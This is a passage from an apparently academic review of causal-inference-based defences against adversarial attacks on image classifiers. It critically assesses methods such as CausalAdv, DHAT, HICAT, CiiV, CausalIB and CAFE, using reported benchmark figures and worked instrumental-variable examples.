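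The authors also attacked CausalAdv-M with a version of PGD that targets its full loss, including the style terms, and accuracy fell only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Running ordinary PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 48.05%. They take this larger drop as a good sign, because a stronger attack should do more harm if the gradients are informative. But it also means that the 20-step result overstated the network's robustness by nearly four points, so the AutoAttack gains of 1.6 to 2.0 points are better evidence.

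### Whether another auxiliary loss would do as well

A gain from adding the style terms supports the causal account only if it occurs because the terms concern style. Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with another kind of auxiliary classifier, such as one that uses a random part of the representation. Without that control, the general effects of adding a second classifier explain the gain at least as well. Training a second classifier on the same representation, with attacked images and a margin, makes more of the representation predict the label robustly. It also regularises the model, which would explain the reduced overfitting.

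Several of the paper's results fit this explanation. The main ResNet-18 figures use a neural network for $g$, although the bound derived from the Gaussian model covers only a linear $g$. With a linear $g$, which follows the derivation more closely, CausalAdv-M scored 53.36% instead of 54.44%. Robust accuracy showed no clear trend as the weight $\lambda$ increased from 0.2 to 2.0, staying between 53.2% and 54.4%. The gain also shrank from 2.5 points to 0.9 when the style terms were added to TRADES, so the extra term in TRADES, which has no causal motivation, already provides much of the same benefit.

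Zhang and colleagues tried to link CausalAdv-M's gain over standard adversarial training to spurious correlations. They sorted test images into ten groups by how much the predicted label distribution changed under attack, and found the gain on the images with large changes. However, attacks do the most damage on those images, so almost any better defence would improve results on them.

### Losses that suppress style

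Penalising a network when its output varies with style is a more direct use of the content and style distinction. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, divide the hidden features of an image into core features, whose distribution within a class stays roughly the same across domains, and style features, whose distribution within a class can change. Rotation, brightness and a person's posture are examples of style. Their method, CoRe, needs an identifier for a small fraction of the images that marks which ones show the same thing, such as two photographs of one person. It groups images with the same class and identifier and penalises the variance of the predictions within each group. In its simplest form, the loss is

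$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, X, Y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\theta(X) \mid Y, \mathrm{ID}\big)\big]$$

where $f_\theta(X)$ is the network's prediction. If two photographs of the same person get different scores, only style can account for the difference, so the penalty pushes the scores together.

CoRe's guarantee holds in the limit of large samples and covers shifts in the distribution of style, but not an attacker who searches for the worst pixel change. However, if each group consisted of an image and its adversarial copy, the variance would be a quarter of the squared difference between the two predictions, and the penalty would closely resemble the one in TRADES. The method therefore treats as style whatever varies within a group, such as lighting and pose in photographs of one person, or anything a perturbation can change in an adversarial pair.

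ReLIC, a regulariser that Mitrovic and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets its groups from data augmentation. It is used in self-supervised learning, where a network learns a representation without labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also starts from a causal graph, and it encourages the network to respond in the same way to different augmentations of the same image, such as crops and colour shifts. Designers choose these augmentations because they preserve the content, not because they fool the network, so a network could be invariant to all of them and still fail under PGD.

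Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations*, tried to do without groups. They assume that the input mixes three kinds of hidden variables, namely the causes of the label, its effects, and other variables that it doesn't influence. Their method, CaRI, learns a representation $Z$ that should keep only the causes. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

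$$\max_\phi \min_{z',\, \bar z'} \; I(Z';Y) - I(\bar Z';Y) - \lambda\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $\phi$ is the function that computes $Z$ from the input. The first term favors a representation that still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation, $z'$. In the middle term, $\bar Z$ is a copy of the representation that a second network has shifted by a learned amount, and the loss is higher when $\bar Z$ predicts the label. The last term compresses the representation, so that it drops details that aren't needed to predict the label.

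Yang and colleagues call that shift an intervention. They reason that changing a cause of the label changes the label, while changing one of its effects does not. But the shift happens inside the model and leaves the labels in the data unchanged. Shifting any useful entry of $Z$ would spoil the model's prediction, whether the entry encodes a cause or an effect of the label, so the term doesn't clearly separate the two.

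CaRI was tested under attack on recommendation data rather than images, and the PGD attack perturbed the learned representation instead of the input, so its scores cannot be compared with CIFAR-10 results. A version of CaRI without the intervention term is a more useful comparison. On Yahoo music ratings with randomly chosen test songs, accuracy under attack was 51.9% for a plain model, 59.1% for the version without the term and 60.0% for CaRI. On a clothing dataset with the same kind of test, the figures were 40.2%, 55.4% and 56.6%. About nine tenths of the improvement over the plain model came from parts of the method other than the intervention term, including the training on perturbed representations.

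### Treating the background as the non-causal part

A third approach focuses on the background, the part of an image that people would most readily call style. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence of this kind called DHAT. It builds on UIAT, a 2023 method that uses *inverse* adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make the network more confident in the correct label. UIAT trains the network to make its predictions on attacked images similar to its predictions on these high-confidence images. Zhang, Weng and colleagues found that as the inverse perturbation grows, the attention of a UIAT network spreads into the background, and concluded that its confidence depends partly on features with no causal link to the label.

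DHAT tries to subtract that part:

1. Perturb each training image twice, once to raise the loss and once to lower it.
2. Compute an attention map of the clean image, which shows how much each region contributes to the network's prediction.
3. In the inverse example, blank out every pixel where attention is above a threshold. What is left is the "background".
4. Run the network on this background alone, and subtract the resulting class scores from the scores for the full inverse example.
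5. Train the network so that its prediction on the attacked image matches the corrected scores.

Another term rewards the network for increasing the part of the full image's scores that is orthogonal to the background's scores. The network can do this by relying less on the background, but also by making all its scores larger.

The definition of background depends on what the network already uses, a weakness it shares with CausalAdv's definition of style. If a network recognises sheep by the grass around them, the grass gets high attention and counts as foreground. The attention measurements have the same problem because they define the background as the regions of low activation. They show that attention spreads, but they don't establish that it moves from the sheep to the grass.

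Luo and colleagues, who include several of DHAT's authors, revised DHAT in 2026. Their background-removal experiment on ImageNet had shown that many classes lose accuracy without a background while some gain, so always subtracting the background discards useful evidence. A snowplough is easier to recognise in snow, and in one example DHAT's confidence in the correct label was 70.4%, compared with 90.4% for the revised method, HICAT. HICAT multiplies the background's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 before subtracting them, and a small network predicts this weight for each image.

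That small network learns from a bias score $b$. To compute it, Luo and colleagues replace the object in an image with noise and check how a separate classifier's confidence in the correct label changes:

$$b = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi}$$

where $s^+$ is the drop in confidence, $s^-$ is the rise and $\xi$ is a small constant. A score near $+1$ means that the background is supportive or neutral, and the method keeps it. A score near $-1$ means that it is misleading, and the method subtracts it in full.

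Despite its name, the score mostly shows whether erasing the object lowers or raises confidence, not by how much. Confidence cannot both drop and rise, so either $s^+$ or $s^-$ is zero, and $b$ is close to $+1$ or $-1$ unless the change is tiny. For example, erasing the object might lower confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 in one image and from 0.9 to 0.1 in another. Both images score about $+1$, although the background is nearly sufficient in the first and nearly useless in the second. The ImageNet experiment tested whether backgrounds help by removing them, whereas this score is based on removing objects and so measures something different.

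Both methods nevertheless improved on UIAT when trained under matched conditions. All networks below are WRN-28-10, and each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | CIFAR-100 (8/255) | ImageNet (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 52.17%, 82.94% | 29.03%, 57.65% | 40.18%, 62.64% |
| DHAT | 53.10%, 83.95% | 30.17%, 59.14% | 41.70%, 65.90% |
| HICAT | 54.56%, 85.92% | 31.24%, 62.38% | 42.85%, 67.12% |

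Unlike CausalAdv, the two methods also raised clean accuracy. With a larger network and 200,000 generated images, HICAT reached 62.17% on CIFAR-10. This was almost the same as a 2021 defence trained on 100 million generated images, but 13 points below the record.

Setting the weight separately for each image seems to help. HICAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.99% with the weight fixed at one half, 53.73% with one weight per class, and 54.56% with one per image. A similar comparison on ResNet-18 is harder to trust, because the clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracies that Luo and colleagues report there for the full HICAT are identical to the second decimal to those that Zhang, Weng and colleagues reported for the full DHAT. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree so closely, so the ResNet-18 figures cannot show that HICAT improves on DHAT.

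When Luo and colleagues replaced HICAT's attention maps with object outlines from SAM, a segmentation model, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.56% to 56.10% and its clean accuracy from 85.92% to 87.42%. This is the best evidence that real backgrounds are involved, because the accuracy of the outlines would be expected to make little difference if the method were only a generic regulariser.

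Zhang, Weng and colleagues also point to the robust gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 7.92 points with UIAT to 3.51 with DHAT and 2.86 with HICAT. The gap measures overfitting, although they treat it as a measure of how strongly a network relies on spurious correlations. A network that recognizes cows entirely by the grass they stand on would have no gap if cows stood on grass equally often in the training and test sets.

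It is also unclear how much we can learn from these results about adversarial examples in particular. The attacker in these tests can change every pixel, including those on the animal. A network that relies less on the background gives the attacker fewer pixels to exploit, which could account for a gain of a point or two. Measuring how much of the vulnerability comes from the background would require perturbing only the background, then only the object, and comparing the effects.

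## Vulnerability as confounding, and defences by intervention

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, proposed a defence against correlated features that nobody has identified, whereas defences that subtract the background deal with one that people can see. In their account, hidden patterns such as local textures, small edges and faint shadows influence both the image and the label, so they act as a confounder. A network learns these patterns along with the object, and an attacker needs to change only the patterns. They illustrate this with a classifier of handwritten 1s and 2s, trained on data where most of the 1s have horizontal stripes. Turning the stripes vertical fools the classifier and is much easier than redrawing the digit.

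The defence is called CiiV, for "causal intervention by instrumental variable". It uses a technique from econometrics that can remove confounding even when the confounder is unobserved. Several later defences also use ideas from econometrics.

### An attack as a maximised confounding effect

In Tang and colleagues' graph, $C$ is the hidden pattern, $X$ the image and $Y$ the network's prediction. The arrow $X \to Y$ is the effect that a robust classifier should learn, and $X \leftarrow C \to Y$ is the confounding path. They define the confounding effect as the difference between what one would predict from observing an image and what one would predict from setting it by intervention:

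$$P(Y \mid X=x) - P(Y \mid do(X=x))$$

An attack maximises $P(Y=\bar y \mid X=x+\delta)$ over the permitted perturbations $\delta$, where $\bar y$ is a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues assume that a permitted perturbation cannot change the causal features, so $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ stays fixed. Any gain from the attack must then come from the difference between the two probabilities, which is the confounding effect. They conclude that all attacks maximise this effect, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on their assumption.

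Another problem with the formula is that the confounding effect is zero for every image if $Y$ is the network's prediction. The network computes its prediction only from the pixels it receives, so the prediction is the same whether $x$ came from a camera or someone set the pixels by hand, and the two probabilities are equal. If $Y$ were the true label instead, the arrow $X \to Y$ would mean that the pixels cause the label, and repainting a photograph of a dog would change which animal had been photographed. A more plausible reading is that confounded training data lead the network to learn the wrong parameters, but the formula doesn't express this.

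Tang and colleagues also accuse Ilyas and colleagues of circular reasoning. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by what a permitted perturbation can do to it, so using non-robust features to explain adversarial examples comes close to restating that the examples exist. The charge is partly fair, since the definition does not explain where such features come from. But the definition doesn't guarantee that useful non-robust features exist, and the relabelling experiment could have failed to find any.

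The same criticism applies to CiiV's own confounders. An appendix restricts $C$ to "fragile" patterns. Keyboards, for example, confound the recognition of monitors because the two often appear together, but the appendix excludes them because an attacker is not allowed to add or erase a keyboard. The remaining patterns are those that a small perturbation can change, which is very close to the definition that Tang and colleagues wanted to replace.

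The confounder is known in one experiment, which used generated images of triangles, squares and circles. Each image also contained small coloured blocks whose colour matched the shape 80% of the time. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly erased or recoloured the blocks, while attacks on a CiiV network altered the shapes. This shows that an attacker can exploit a confounder if the network has learned one. However, the perturbation limit was 128/255, half the full range of a colour value, and the blocks are plainly visible, so the experiment provides little evidence about patterns too faint to see.

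### Estimating an effect without observing the confounder

People with more schooling earn more, but part of the reason may be that ability and family background affect both. To isolate the effect of schooling, the economist David Card looked at how close people lived to a college. Living nearby makes it easier to study and presumably doesn't affect earnings in any other way, so any difference in earnings associated with distance should come from schooling. Distance to a college is an *instrumental variable*, which must affect the treatment (schooling), be independent of the confounders (ability and family background), and affect the outcome (earnings) only through the treatment.

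A small example with numbers shows how this works. Let

$$x = c + r + b, \qquad y = 2x + 3c$$

where $c$ is the confounder, $r$ is the instrument and $b$ stands for everything else that affects $x$. All three are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The true effect of $x$ on $y$ is 2, meaning that if someone raises $x$ by one unit and leaves the rest alone, $y$ rises by two.

Ordinary regression estimates the slope as the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$:

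$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{2 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 1}{3} = 3$$

The estimate is too high because a larger $x$ is partly a sign of a larger $c$. When $x$ is one unit higher, $c$ is on average a third of a unit higher, which adds 1 to $y$. The instrumental-variable estimate uses only the variation that comes from $r$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)} = \frac{2}{1} = 2$$

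This is the correct answer, and computing it doesn't require any measurement of $c$.

A bad instrument can give a worse estimate than ordinary regression. If we use $r + c$ as the instrument, it contains some of the confounder, and the estimate becomes $7/2 = 3.5$, which is further from the truth than the regression estimate. If we use $r$ but it also adds $0.5r$ to $y$ directly, the estimate is 2.5. Data on $r$, $x$ and $y$ alone would not reveal either mistake, so justifying an instrument requires knowing how the data arose.

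### Random masks as the instrument

CiiV's instrument is a random mask modelled on the retina, which has many light-sensitive cells at its centre and fewer towards the edge. Tang and colleagues conjecture that this uneven sampling, combined with eye movements, is why people ignore patterns that networks learn. The defence works as follows:

1. Choose one of nine points in the image as the centre of the mask.
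2. Keep each pixel with a probability that falls with its distance from the centre, and blank out the rest.
3. Add random noise to the brightness values $N$ times and average the results. The default is $N = 3$.
4. Repeat this with several masks, and train the network to classify the masked copies while penalising inconsistency between them.

The mask meets one condition for an instrument, because a random number generator makes it independent of whatever is in the image. In the linear case, one then estimates the causal effect by dividing the instrument's effect on $y$ by its effect on $x$. But an earlier version of the paper instead averages the network's predictions over masks. In the numerical example, averaging $y$ over many values of $r$ while $c$ and $b$ stay fixed gives $2(c+b) + 3c$, which removes the instrument but leaves the confounder.

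The penalty in the earlier version measures how far the network's features for each mask are from their average over all masks. In the example, $y$ varies with $r$ only through the term $2r$. The penalty would therefore shrink the causal coefficient, 2, but not the confounding coefficient, 3.

The October 2021 version has a better-aimed penalty, which uses the mask's *coverage* $\alpha$, the share of pixels that it keeps. It rewards a network whose output responds linearly to coverage. In the paper's linear model, the output for a masked image is a causal term proportional to $\alpha$ plus a confounding term, $w_{cy}c$, that doesn't depend on the mask. For two masks $i$ and $j$, the causal terms cancel and the penalty is

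$$|\alpha_i - \alpha_j| \cdot |w_{cy}\, c|$$

This penalty does target the confounder, but it is zero if the two masks have equal coverage, however much the network relies on the confounder. Under the paper's settings, its formula implies that a mask on a CIFAR-10 image keeps about 95% of the pixels whether it is centred in the middle or near a corner, so any two masks differ by about one percentage point. A large enough weight on the penalty could make up for a small difference in coverage, but it has no effect when coverage is equal.

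A mask covers the confounding pattern as well as the object. If it hides both in the same proportion, the whole output is proportional to $\alpha$, and the penalty is zero for every pair of masks. Tang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that causal features are global structures that change consistently from mask to mask, while adversarial patterns are local and break down under masking. They do not test this assumption, and it is doubtful for these attacks because, in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, blanking out 5% of the image's entries would reduce the total shift by only about 5%.

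### How much of CiiV's robustness comes from noise

On CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues report 43.23% accuracy for CiiV under AutoAttack with the usual per-pixel limit, compared with 43.18% for their PGD adversarial training. CiiV therefore matched adversarial training without using adversarial examples, and its clean accuracy was about three points higher. On mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of larger photographs, CiiV did worse, with 8.73% compared with 13.52% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, CiiV had 23.05% robust accuracy, compared with 18.32% for the masks without the penalty. The penalty therefore helps, but its derivation gives little reason to think that it does so by removing a confounder. Training a network to respond consistently to random versions of an image is a useful regulariser even if it removes no confounder.

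The noise matters far more than the masks. When Tang and colleagues varied $N$ on CIFAR-10, they got these results:

| Noise draws averaged ($N$) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.44% | 59.17% | 57.25% |
| 2 | 85.84% | 55.01% | 48.36% |
| 3 (default) | 86.89% | 50.75% | 43.23% |
| 4 | 87.71% | 48.39% | 40.14% |
| 5 | 88.29% | 46.35% | 37.87% |

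Averaging fewer draws leaves more noise in the image, and going from five draws to one adds 19 points of robust accuracy. Tang and colleagues also tried a different mask formula, which as printed keeps over 99% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. By contrast, removing almost all the masking in this way lowered robust accuracy by only about two points from the default, to 41.05%.

Noise can raise a measured score by teaching the network to ignore small changes, which is real robustness, or by making the attacker's gradients unreliable. The second possibility is hard to rule out given the earlier version's formula. It divides each noisy brightness value by its own magnitude and sets negative results to 0, so every draw gives either 0 or 1. The true slope of this function is zero almost everywhere. The layer has usable gradients only because the formula treats the divisor as a constant when computing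 them, which gives the attacker a substitute for the true slope. Tang and colleagues call the layer "fully differentiable" and say that it doesn't suffer from unreliable gradients.

The sampling is also random at test time, at least in the earlier version, which uses one or more samples per prediction. An attacker who plans for this should average the gradient over many samples before each step. Tang and colleagues ran such an attack with ten samples per step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.03% under ordinary PGD-20 to 35.57%. This is below the 37.03% that their network trained with PGD adversarial training scored under ordinary PGD-20, and averaging would not help against that network because it isn't random. The October version, which has the AutoAttack results, doesn't describe how it uses the masks at test time and reports no attack that averages over the randomness, so its 43.23%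 may be an overestimate.

Other results from the earlier version also look suspicious. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, did not lower CiiV's accuracy, which was 75.23% under attack and 75.00% without it. The same attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 71.65% to 38.05%. CiiV's accuracy also barely changed under a PGD attack that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. These two attacks account for more than four fifths of CiiV's lead over PGD adversarial training in the paper's overall score. They may have failed because random noise can easily undo a perturbation that only just crosses a decision boundary.

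Tang and colleagues also tried an attack that skips the sampling layer when computing gradients. Accuracy rose to 63.82%. This shows only that the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD, though they took it as proof that the layer doesn't obfuscate gradients.

A more informative test removes the randomness while the attacker computes the perturbation. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020) did this for a network whose first layers imitate part of the brain's visual system and whose simulated neurons vary randomly. Much of the robustness remained, so the study concluded that the later layers had learned more robust representations from training with random variation. It also found that randomness alone could not explain the results. Randomness alone may not explain CiiV's robustness either, but its published experiments don't settle this.

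Retina-like sampling can also be justified without a causal account. In *SAFER-AiD*, Liu, Ts’o and colleagues (2025) base a defence on uneven sampling and eye movements, which they justify by the evolved mechanisms of human vision rather than by a confounder.

### Noise in the features as the instrument

A different group, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), later reran CiiV as a baseline for their own defence in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. On CIFAR-10, they measured 26.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below the original 43.23%, but they used AlexNet, a much older architecture than the original's ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, they used ResNet-34 and measured 18.34%, compared with the original 23.05%. They ran the same standard attacks on all the methods they compared, so the rerun doesn't answer the question about randomness.

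Their own defence, CausalIB, treats style as the confounder, as in $X \leftarrow S \to Y$, and gives backgrounds, colours and camera angles as examples. It builds on the information bottleneck, which trains a network to keep information about the label while discarding other information about the image. The version they use represents each image by a distribution over features instead of one fixed vector. Hua and colleagues add Gaussian noise $r_i$ to these features as the instrument, and estimate the causal effect as the change in output per unit of noise:

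$$w_i = \frac{Y[x_{r_i}] - Y[x]}{r_i}$$

where $Y[x]$ is the output without noise and $Y[x_{r_i}]$ the output with it. The loss adds a penalty for differences between these estimates:

$$-I(Z;Y) + \alpha I(Z;X) + \beta \sum_{i \ne j} \| w_i - w_j \|$$

Here $Z$ is the compressed representation, $I$ is mutual information, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

The noise meets the conditions for an instrument more clearly than CiiV's masks do, because it comes from a random number generator and can affect the output only through the features. But it is used to estimate the network's response to its own features, which anyone with access to the network can compute directly. In the linear model that Hua and colleagues use to derive the method, $w_i$ is the same for every draw of noise, so the penalty is zero whether or not the network relies on style. In a real network, the penalty favours an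 output that changes at a steady rate as the features change. This is a form of smoothing, which could well help against small perturbations without separating style from content.

CausalIB reached 28.7% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, ten points more than the information bottleneck alone (18.60%) and two more than CiiV. On MNIST, adding the causal penalty to the bottleneck raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 38.98% to 53.71%, at a generous perturbation limit of 50/255. Accuracy fell to 20.49% when the penalty was twenty times as heavy. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model doesn't describe deep networks accurately, and that adversarial training still does much better on CIFAR-10, with 61.20% under PGD-20 compared with CausalIB's 35.89%. Their figure for adversarial training is oddly high for AlexNet, since Zhang, Gong and colleagues got only 51.92% with ResNet-18 under an attack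 of the same name and limit. The absolute numbers may therefore not be comparable with other papers' results.

They also cite earlier work that found that information-bottleneck defences of this type can obfuscate gradients. As evidence that their defence doesn't, they note that PGD does more damage than FGSM, that white-box attacks do more than black-box ones, and that accuracy collapses when the perturbation limit is large. A defence can pass these sensible checks and still have gradients that mislead an attacker.

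### The perturbation itself as the instrument

Kim, Lee and Ro applied instrumental variables to networks that had already had adversarial training. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, looked for the part of an attacked image's internal representation that still leads to the right answer, and called it the causal features. Their instrument is the change that the attack makes to the representation:

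$$Z = F_{adv} - F_{natural}$$

where $F_{natural}$ and $F_{adv}$ are the features of the clean and the attacked image in the network's last convolutional layer. The treatment is $F_{adv}$, and the outcome is the causal features.

Their estimator uses the generalised method of moments. If a model $h$ has captured the true effect of the treatment, its remaining errors should be uncorrelated with every function of the instrument. In the numerical example, with the linear model $h(x) = ax$, the correlation between error and instrument comes from

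$$\mathbb{E}[(y - ax)\, r] = 2 - a$$

which is zero at the correct slope, $a = 2$. A deep network has no such simple formula, so Kim and colleagues train two networks against each other:

$$\min_h \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(h) \cdot g(Z)\big]$$

Here $\psi(h)$ is the error of $h$, and the second network $g$ searches for the function of the instrument that exposes the largest remaining correlation. No one can observe the true causal features, so the method measures the error by the probability that the rest of the network gives to the correct label. Another term keeps the average of $g(Z)$ close to that of real attacks.

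The weak point is the instrument. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image, the label and the network's parameters, so $Z$ can easily depend on the same hidden factors that confound the treatment. This is like using $r + c$ in the numerical example, which gave a worse estimate than no instrument at all. Kim and colleagues test three conditions:

- **Relevance**, that the instrument affects the treatment. They find correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between $Z$ and $F_{adv}$. This is convincing, as $F_{adv}$ is by definition $F_{natural} + Z$.
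- **Independence from the outcome error.** They point out that adversarially trained networks classify some attacked images correctly, for example 44.8% on CIFAR-10 with the VGG-16 architecture. Partial robustness doesn't show that the errors are independent of the perturbation.
- **No direct effect on the outcome.** They feed $Z$ alone into the rest of the network and get 0.0% accuracy, so they conclude that it contains no useful information about the label.

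The last result suggests the opposite. An accuracy of 0.0% is far worse than guessing, which means the network almost never predicts the correct class. This can happen only if $Z$ carries information about the label, as one would expect from a perturbation designed to move the prediction away from that label.

Kim and colleagues also report that their causal features give much higher accuracy under attack than the ordinary features of attacked images. But they compute the causal features as $F_{natural} + h(Z)$, where $F_{natural}$ is the features of the clean image. A model $h$ that always returned zero would therefore recover the network's clean accuracy, so high accuracy is weak evidence that $h$ captures anything causal.

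This construction means they can't use $h$ directly as a defence, since that would require the clean version of each attacked image. Instead, their method, CAFE, searches for a small perturbation of the clean training image that reproduces the prediction from the causal features. It then adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's prediction on the attacked image towards its prediction on this perturbed image. This resembles UIAT's use of inverse adversarial examples.

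CAFE produced consistent gains. Kim and colleagues added it to five kinds of adversarial training on three architectures and three datasets, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 combinations, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. These are some of its results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Training method | Without CAFE | With CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 43.0% | 46.2% |
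| | TRADES | 46.1% | 46.7% |
| | HELP | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial training | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| | TRADES | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| | HELP | 50.3% | 51.3% |

HELP, the strongest baseline in the comparison, is another variant of adversarial training. The gains are largest over standard adversarial training and only about a point over better baselines, much as CausalAdv's were. They are more credible than CiiV's because the method doesn't rely on random noise at test time. However, they are better evidence for the training method than for the causal interpretation, because pulling predictions on attacked images towards a more accurate target could help whether or not the target came from a valid instrument. Testing targets from an ordinary network, trained to correct the features without the instrumental-variable objective, would help to separate the two explanations.

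### Double machine learning

The same group also tried double machine learning, which needs no instrument, in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (2023). This method estimates the effect of a treatment when the confounders are observed but may affect the treatment and outcome in complicated ways. It first predicts the treatment and outcome from the confounders, then compares the parts of each that the confounders did not predict.

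In the numerical example, suppose we can measure $c$. The best prediction of $x$ from $c$ is $c$, which leaves a remainder of $r + b$. The best prediction of $y$ is $5c$, which leaves $2(r+b)$. Regressing the second remainder on the first gives the correct slope of 2. With flexible models, we fit the predictions on one part of the data and compute the remainders on another, then swap the parts. This procedure, called cross-fitting, keeps overfitting in the first step from biasing the estimate.

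In the adversarial version, the treatment is the perturbation $t$ and the clean image $x$ takes the place of the observed confounder. The causal parameter $\theta$ describes how strongly the perturbation moves the network's prediction away from its prediction on the clean image. The estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[-\left(\frac{1}{p(T=t \mid x)} - 1\right)\frac{\partial}{\partial t} f(x+t)\right]$$

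where $f$ is the network and the expectation is over perturbations. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to a further change in the image. The factor in front gives more weight to perturbations that are less probable for that image. For instance, the weight is 1 if the probability is 0.5 and 9 if it is 0.1.

This approach assumes that, for a given image, nothing else influences both the perturbation and the outcome. That assumption is doubtful when an attacker uses the label and the network's parameters, because both also affect how far the prediction moves. The method also needs the perturbation to vary for the same image. If an attack always produced the same perturbation for a given image, that perturbation's probability would be 1 and the estimate would be zero, no matter how vulnerable the network was. Random starting points in PGD provide some variation, but it is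 unclear how to assign reliable probabilities to perturbations with thousands of entries.

The formula also makes the causal estimate $\hat\theta$ proportional to the network's input gradient when the weight is held fixed. The paper cites earlier work in which larger gradients go with greater vulnerability, but this relationship already follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, which involves no confounder. Showing that the causal estimate adds something would require comparing a defence that reduces $\hat\theta$ with one that only penalises large gradients.

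## Predicting causes from effects as the source of vulnerability

Bernhard Schölkopf, Niki Kilbertus and Giambattista Parascandolo suggest that image classifiers are easy to attack because they predict causes from effects. Their account depends only on the direction of causation between label and image, and needs neither a confounder nor a division of the image into content and style.

### Causal and anticausal learning

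Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call a prediction task *causal* if the input causes the output and *anticausal* if the output causes the input. Predicting from a genome how a cell will splice its genetic messages is causal, while inferring from an image which digit the writer intended is anticausal.

They assume that a mechanism is independent of what goes into it. $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$ then contains no information about $P(\text{cause})$, and either can change without the other. The reverse conditional has no such independence, because Bayes' rule builds it from both:

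$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{effect}) = \frac{P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})}{P(\text{effect})}$$

For example, suppose 20% of handwritten 1s and 10% of handwritten 7s look like the same ambiguous stroke. If 1s and 7s are equally common, the stroke is a 1 with probability 2/3. If 7s become four times as common as 1s, the probability drops to 1/3, even though people still write each digit the same way. For anticausal tasks, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$ and then applying Bayes' rule, which is what a generative classifier does.

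The principle has some empirical support from semi-supervised learning. It implies that unlabeled inputs should help a learner only in anticausal tasks, and results from three earlier studies fitted that prediction. The 2012 paper does not discuss adversarial attacks.

### From shifted inputs to attacks

Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, extends the idea to adversarial examples. He describes an attack as an intervention on the input, optimised to expose the fragility of the anticausal conditional (the distribution of causes given effects). He hypothesises that adversarial examples should be "impossible, or at least harder to find" in tasks that predict effects from causes, because a network that has learned a mechanism of nature should withstand such interventions.

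The argument is most convincing for a perfect predictor. Suppose that $y$ causes $x$ through $x = y + \text{noise}$, where $y$ and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The best prediction of $y$ from $x$ is $x/2$. Now suppose that $x$ causes $y$ through $y = x/2 + \text{noise}$, where $x$ has variance 2 and the noise has variance 1/2. The two cases produce statistically identical data, so a learner would arrive at the same predictor in both. If someone raises $x$ by 1, the prediction rises by 0.5. If $x$ is the cause, $y$ also rises by 0.5 and the prediction is still right, but if $x$ is the effect, $y$ does not change and the prediction is off by 0.5.

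Causal direction can therefore matter because it affects what the right answer is after the perturbation. The predictor is equally sensitive in both worlds, since it is the same predictor. Predicting effects from causes helps only if the attacker changes the cause itself. If someone edits a genome file before a program reads it, the cell is unchanged, and the prediction about that cell is as wrong as it would be in an anticausal task.

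Schölkopf and colleagues themselves warned in 2012 that a stable mechanism does not make a learned rule stable, because a rule fitted to finite data may be poor where training inputs were rare. Suppose an effect depends on only one of 1,000 independent causes, $y = x_1$, and each cause has variance one. A regression on limited data finds the right weight for $x_1$ but leaves a stray weight of 0.01, positive or negative, on each of the other 999. On ordinary inputs the stray terms mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.3. An attacker who can shift every cause by up to 0.1 can move the prediction by 1.0 through the stray weights alone, while the true effect changes by at most 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument therefore applies whether a model predicts causes from effects or effects from causes.

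### Searching for the cause of an image

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, give a different reason to expect trouble in the anticausal direction. Many simple functions are hard to invert. Multiplying two primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product is not. A small error in an effect can also lead to a large error in the inferred cause, even if the mechanism itself is smooth. A network that maps images straight to labels has to approximate such an inverse. They propose using the forward mechanism instead:

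1. Pick a candidate cause $z$, such as a particular object seen from a particular angle.
2. Run the causal model $g$, for instance a 3D rendering engine, to produce the image $g(z)$.
3. If $g(z)$ equals the given image, return the label of $z$. Otherwise try the next candidate.
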